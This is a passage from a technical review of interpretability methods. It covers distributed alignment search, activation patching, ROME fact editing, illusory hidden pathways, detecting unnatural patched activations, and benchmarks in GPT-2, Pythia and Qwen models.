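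Makelov and colleagues also tried an MLP layer with random weights. They trained DAS on its activations and added the change in its output caused by the patch to the real layer 8's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original one had. A working direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned, since one can exist just because of the layer's position in the model.

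### Why editing a fact can work in the wrong layer

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They used their patching results to choose which layer to edit, assuming that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it.

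*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J. It scored each edit by how far it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, even though patching located many of the facts at other layers. It averaged above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the patching effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

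Makelov and colleagues first showed that patching through hidden pathways can change which facts a model recalls. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL can recall and used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer for each pair that would swap one answer for the other. Patching along these directions had a strong effect, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

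They then proved that every patch of this kind has an equivalent edit. ROME adds a matrix a bᵀ to the layer's output matrix W, so an activation u produces an extra output of (b · u) a. A patch from A into B changes the layer's output by (p_A − p_B) W v. If a equals that vector and b satisfies b · act_B = 1, the edit produces the same change at the patched token. The edit also applies at every other token, but in their tests this made a negligible difference to the answers.

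The reverse also holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, removing each activation's component along a chosen direction could closely imitate ROME's edits. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

An edit can therefore work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. The layer's neurons respond to the subject, its output matrix can write a new answer into the residual stream, and the edit connects the two. A successful edit thus does not show that the layer stored the original fact. This is not a flaw in ROME, since its purpose is to change the model.

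Hase and colleagues had made a similar but less specific suggestion, that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They also found that patching results did little to predict where fine-tuning would work best. The equivalence proof covers only edits of ROME's form, so it doesn't directly explain the fine-tuning result.

The mismatch may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared patching and editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, patching and editing results correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers. The 0.98 doesn't contradict the finding of Hase and colleagues, because they compared individual facts rather than layers.

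### Is the pathway really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions illusory, but they point out a difficulty with their own toy network. The choice of three hidden units as the basic parts is arbitrary, and the same network looks different if we describe its hidden state along three other perpendicular axes:

| Axis | Value on input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 | Carries the signal |
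| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 | Dormant |

The supposedly illusory direction now carries the whole signal, since x/√2 × √2 = x. The original third unit is now a mixture of a disconnected axis and a dormant one. We can't choose between the two descriptions based on the network's behavior on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues answer that real models have meaningful boundaries between components. A similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the neurons of MLP layer 8 with activations from outside the layer, such as the signal from the S-inhibition heads. Many studies have found that attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs, which is a reason to keep them separate. This convention is reasonable but unproven, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation.

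They also consider whether MLP layer 8 contains two real position signals that cancel each other out. Patching the whole layer would then have no effect, even though patching one of the signals would. They think this is unlikely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact, and because the same argument would apply to every MLP layer between two communicating components. I think the experiment with random weights is the better evidence, since training cannot have put canceling signals into a layer that was never trained.

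### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. Several of them, including Atticus Geiger, had developed DAS. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the word "illusion".

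Their main objection is that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a direction that everyone accepts. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what is left keeps only 20% of the effect, so with x = 1 and x′ = 3 the output is 1.4 instead of 3.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patch formula requires a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the parts. Rescaling removes the discrepancy here, although they expect it to make the discrepancy larger. The rescaled remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched hidden state is (1, 0.8, 1.4), and the output is 2 × 0.8 + 1.4 = 3.

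The illusory direction also passes the test, because it has the same rescaled remainder. The toy network has a single output, so it has only one connected direction, and patching along that direction always sets the output to x′. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real one. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are more informative, because there the test separated the MLP direction from the residual stream direction.

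Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a real representation can have a disconnected part, because earlier layers may produce variation that later layers ignore. A large disconnected part is therefore not enough reason to reject a direction. The MLP direction is suspect because its effect largely depends on its disconnected part.

They also dispute the size of the IOI effect. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a null result. A ratio of logit differences can suggest a large effect when little has changed. For example, if the patch lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the prediction stays the same.

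The model in that example starts with almost no preference, whereas GPT-2 small strongly prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component rarely flips an answer, because several heads contribute to it. Wu and colleagues' own replication supports this, since DAS directions in individual layer 8 heads flipped 0% of predictions, even in the two heads known to carry the position signal. The replication also found flip rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, so the two groups largely agree on the measurements and on where the position signal is.

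The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some way to produce one particular answer. According to the conference version, the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. These directions therefore reveal little about how the model represents facts in general. They still help explain ROME, which also changes one fact at a time.

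### When a direction has more effect than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, approach the dispute by asking more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than all of it. They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effect of patching the whole is, to a first approximation, the sum of the effects of patching each part. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

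The toy network is linear, so the effects of the separate patches add exactly. Patching from 3 into 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 2, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2, and patching the third unit raises it by 2. The total is 2, which is the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. If effects also add approximately in MLP layer 8, the directions that DAS left out have a combined effect of about −8 − 46.7 = −55 percentage points.

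Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the usual objectives for training DAS, which keep rewarding a larger effect and so favor directions that leave out whatever opposes that effect. Training DAS to match the network's own effect removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, evidence that DAS has isolated a concept more cleanly.

This complicates the advice from Makelov and colleagues to run DAS in the residual stream and check the result by other means. The stream is a bottleneck because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and, as a precaution, chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of each other instead of ones with a large patching effect. It argues that values from independent subspaces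 can be combined without creating out-of-distribution activations.

But the residual stream at one position is a bottleneck only for that position, and later layers can still use information from other positions through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the residual stream sites they tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess passed through attention. Even the successful IOI direction scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream, so its score probably overstates how much the model relies on that direction.

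## Telling harmless out-of-distribution activations from misleading ones

A hidden pathway misleads a researcher only when a patch creates an out-of-distribution activation, but many out-of-distribution activations are harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, examines how such activations arise and when they matter.

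Mixing parts of natural activations easily produces an unnatural one. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and natural activations fill a disk of radius r around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk, about 1.41r from the center. The only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because in a box the allowed range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. The same reasoning applies to patching a whole component, if we treat its output and the rest of the model's state as the coordinates.

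Grant and colleagues then tested the common methods of mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder reconstruction and DAS in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of activations. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with a version rebuilt from a small number of learned features. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a second set of natural activations was.

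The paper plots these distances without giving numbers, but *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports some for activations reconstructed by sparse autoencoders. It uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructed and natural activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of natural activations.

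### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when the change is along a disconnected direction. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes the model's behavior in contexts the researcher didn't test.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change along a disconnected direction can't affect a claim about the next layer's overall computation, but it can affect a claim about a single weight's contribution. A hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants a direction that controls the output, but it does matter for localization, which is a claim about how the model works on ordinary inputs.

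A small network from the same paper shows how one patch can work in both ways. It has four inputs and three units, and predicts class A if the units' sum is positive:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average of class B from the average of class A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this difference to a class B activation.

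| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

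Both patches change the answer to A, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count both as successes. In case 1 the change comes from unit 3, which does not fire on any of the four natural activations. In case 2 it comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural class A input.

Distance from the natural activations doesn't separate the two cases either, because each patched activation is √0.75 ≈ 0.87 from its nearest natural neighbor. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. This undoes the change in case 1, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But the patched activation in case 2 moves to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0, so the correction also undoes a change that used a natural unit. The network doesn't assign this point to class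 A, even though it is the average of the two class A activations.

An extended version of the network has a third class, C, which depends on a separate context value. On natural inputs, the network predicts C only when this value exceeds 1.25. After the case 1 patch, activity in unit 3 lowers the threshold to 0.75. If every test input has a context value below 0.75, the researcher will not see this side effect.

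### A benchmark with planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, subject-verb agreement, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, a gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

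Each planted unit reads the input of a later MLP layer along one direction and stays at zero unless the input along that direction exceeds the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces. The units therefore don't affect the model's answers to those prompts, but a patch can push the input past the threshold. In three of the four designs, the pathway visibly affects single neurons, either by activating new ones or by driving existing ones out of their natural range. In the fourth, it acts through 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

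Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. Whenever one produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted units. If the answer then flipped, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They then compared detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of average AUROCs across the models and tasks.

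| Detection method | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor or local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unnatural part to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

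The methods in the first two rows measure how unusual the activation is at the patched site. Local PCA fits a flat surface through neighboring natural activations and measures the patched activation's distance from it. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The procedure in the third row, from Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations from other prompts and checks whether the output changes.

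On the gender task, nearest-neighbor and local-PCA distances scored only 0.21 to 0.46. Patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the activations can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. The size of this effect probably depends on the pathways' strength, which they fixed in advance.

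These results cast doubt on some current safeguards. The *reward-lens* library flags activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2 and labels them pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. But a genuine patch can also produce activations far from natural ones and have a large effect, as in case 2 of the small network. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its patches in Gemma 3 by showing that the altered activations had nearly the same direction and length as the clean ones. Its better evidence is that the activations shifted by similar amounts at several token positions, but the patches had the reported effect at only one. General disruption would not easily explain this difference, though a hidden pathway at that position still could.

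### How Hidden-Pathway Contribution works

Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the patched model and record its answer and logit difference.
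3. Repeat the patched run, but clamp each later neuron to its natural range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

Suppose the patched logit difference is 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the typical natural value is 3. HPC is then (4 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range added as much to the logit difference as an ordinary prompt typically produces. If the divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers, clamping leaves the logit difference unchanged and HPC is 0.

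HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the activations of single neurons fell outside their ranges. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, because clamping reverses almost exactly what these pathways do. When only the combination of activations was unnatural, HPC scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

The disk example shows why this weakness exists. Each coordinate of the patched point (r, r) is within its natural range of −r to r, but the point lies outside the disk, so clamping each coordinate separately can't correct it. Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted through similar natural activations before clamping. This raised the score for unnatural combinations to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on subject-verb agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, the score reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so they consider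 these pathways an unsolved problem.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that single neurons reveal. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got more than half their logit difference from those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17% to 76% in the larger models. DAS seems to use either the planted or the natural route, depending on which is easier. Liu and Chen attribute the low GPT-2 figure to the strength of the natural signal for subject-verb agreement.

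They also tested restricted DAS, which can't use the direction DAS found in the original model or the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most. This restriction should exclude most of the natural signal. Restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, and the planted pathways dominated in at least 76% of those successes. A direction that works after the researcher excludes the obvious signal is therefore poor evidence of a second natural representation.

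### How often this happens in unmodified models

The benchmark shows that DAS uses a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how often such pathways exist naturally. To investigate this, Liu and Chen counted successful interventions in the original models with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural logit difference. They added the IOI task in every model except Pythia-1.4B.

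None of the successful full activation patches met this criterion. For mean-difference patching and DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for any model and task. These results are reassuring for ordinary patching, at least with respect to errors that HPC can detect.

Even restricted DAS usually passed. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the original DAS direction and the direction of greatest variation (k = 1). DAS then succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, never with an HPC above 1. The natural signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

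Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on subject-verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the gender task exceeding the threshold at k = 1. All came from patches at the final token in layer 20. They depended on neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but that the patch pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate for the clamping through self-repair.

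In a test on the planted pathways with the same threshold, HPC detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unnatural. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention or at other positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second later MLP layer. The low rates in unmodified models therefore don't rule out hidden pathways in general.

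### Testing whether later layers use the new value

Another approach is to change what the model has to do after the patch. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write each new state. They then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. If later layers use the edited state, the model should apply the next move to it.

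It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the patch had merely pushed the model toward one fixed answer.

Shih and colleagues also examined steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, in Qwen and Llama models without this special training. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the natural activations for the two behaviors. When scaled down to that typical length, they had almost no effect. These vectors controlled the output without recreating the activation that the model normally uses. Since the researchers selected tasks and layers where steering worked well, the results don't show how common this is.

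### Keeping activations closer to natural ones

Grant and colleagues propose training DAS with an additional penalty, the counterfactual latent loss. It penalizes the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that represent the pair of values the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this loss alone reduced the divergence along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way.

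This makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't target them, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and Chen's results suggest that minimizing distance at the patched site is the wrong way to avoid pernicious divergence. Their penalty instead measures how far later MLP activations are from natural ones. They tested it on the gender task in GPT-2, again using planted pathways that can be detected from single neurons.

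| Training method | Success rate | Successes dominated by planted pathways |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94–98% | 98.5–100% |
| DAS with the penalty | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted DAS | 34.5–66% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS with the penalty | 17–41% | 92–100% |

The penalty works well when DAS can find the natural mechanism instead. When the restriction excludes that mechanism, the penalty prevents some false successes, but nearly all the remaining false successes still use the planted pathways.

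Other 2026 work corrects the activations themselves. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion natural activations, then added noise to steered activations and used the diffusion model to remove it. This moved the activations closer to natural ones, and the steered language model wrote more fluent text for the same steering effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering along a curve fitted through natural activations kept the output closer to its target than steering in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the same idea, and *MANCE* (2026) applies a related idea to erasing concepts, on the hypothesis that edits near natural activations disturb other concepts less. These methods may reduce the side effects of steering, but fluent output doesn't show that the model used its normal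 mechanism.

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable under the researcher's hypothesis. Liu and Chen describe it as a way to keep tests in distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that introduce divergence. Both can be right, because each replacement activation is in distribution, but the combination may not be.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can harm performance. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information that makes the model respond as if it had a different input, or in a way it never did on any training input. Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. Since any replacement unrelated to the input deletes the same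 information, Li and Janson attribute any damage such replacements do beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing activations with zeros, 33% as much as replacing them with their average, and 18% as much as replacing them with activations from random other prompts. Most of the "importance" measured by these older methods therefore came from spoofing, even when the replacements came from other prompts and were each natural on their own.

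Optimal ablation also sharpened factual-recall tracing in GPT-2 XL. When Li and Janson removed the subject with an optimal constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with Gaussian noise. Average recovery around layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. But optimal ablation doesn't eliminate spoofing, because every possible constant may carry some information. Its objective also doesn't require the constant to resemble a natural activation.

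### Why the size of a patch matters

A large patch can make results harder to interpret even without a hidden pathway. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, extend the interaction between toy components A and B to a real component and everything that bypasses it. The noising effect minus the denoising effect equals

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the information that bypasses it, and H measures the average curvature of the later layers' response. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly. In GPT-2 small, it grew roughly in proportion to the size of the patch for six IOI heads with different roles.

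Noising and denoising therefore tend to agree when the prompts are similar. In subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differed by one word, they ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three new names. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, the correlation was only 0.10.

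When the corrupted prompt contained three new names, denoising gave head 9.9, a name mover, an effect of 2.575, the highest of any head, but noising gave it an effect of only 0.294, which ranked twelfth.

However, very similar prompts can hide parts of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt used three new names, noising ranked head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, second of 144 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that merely swapping the names leaves this head and the other three of its type outside the top 26, because the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name.
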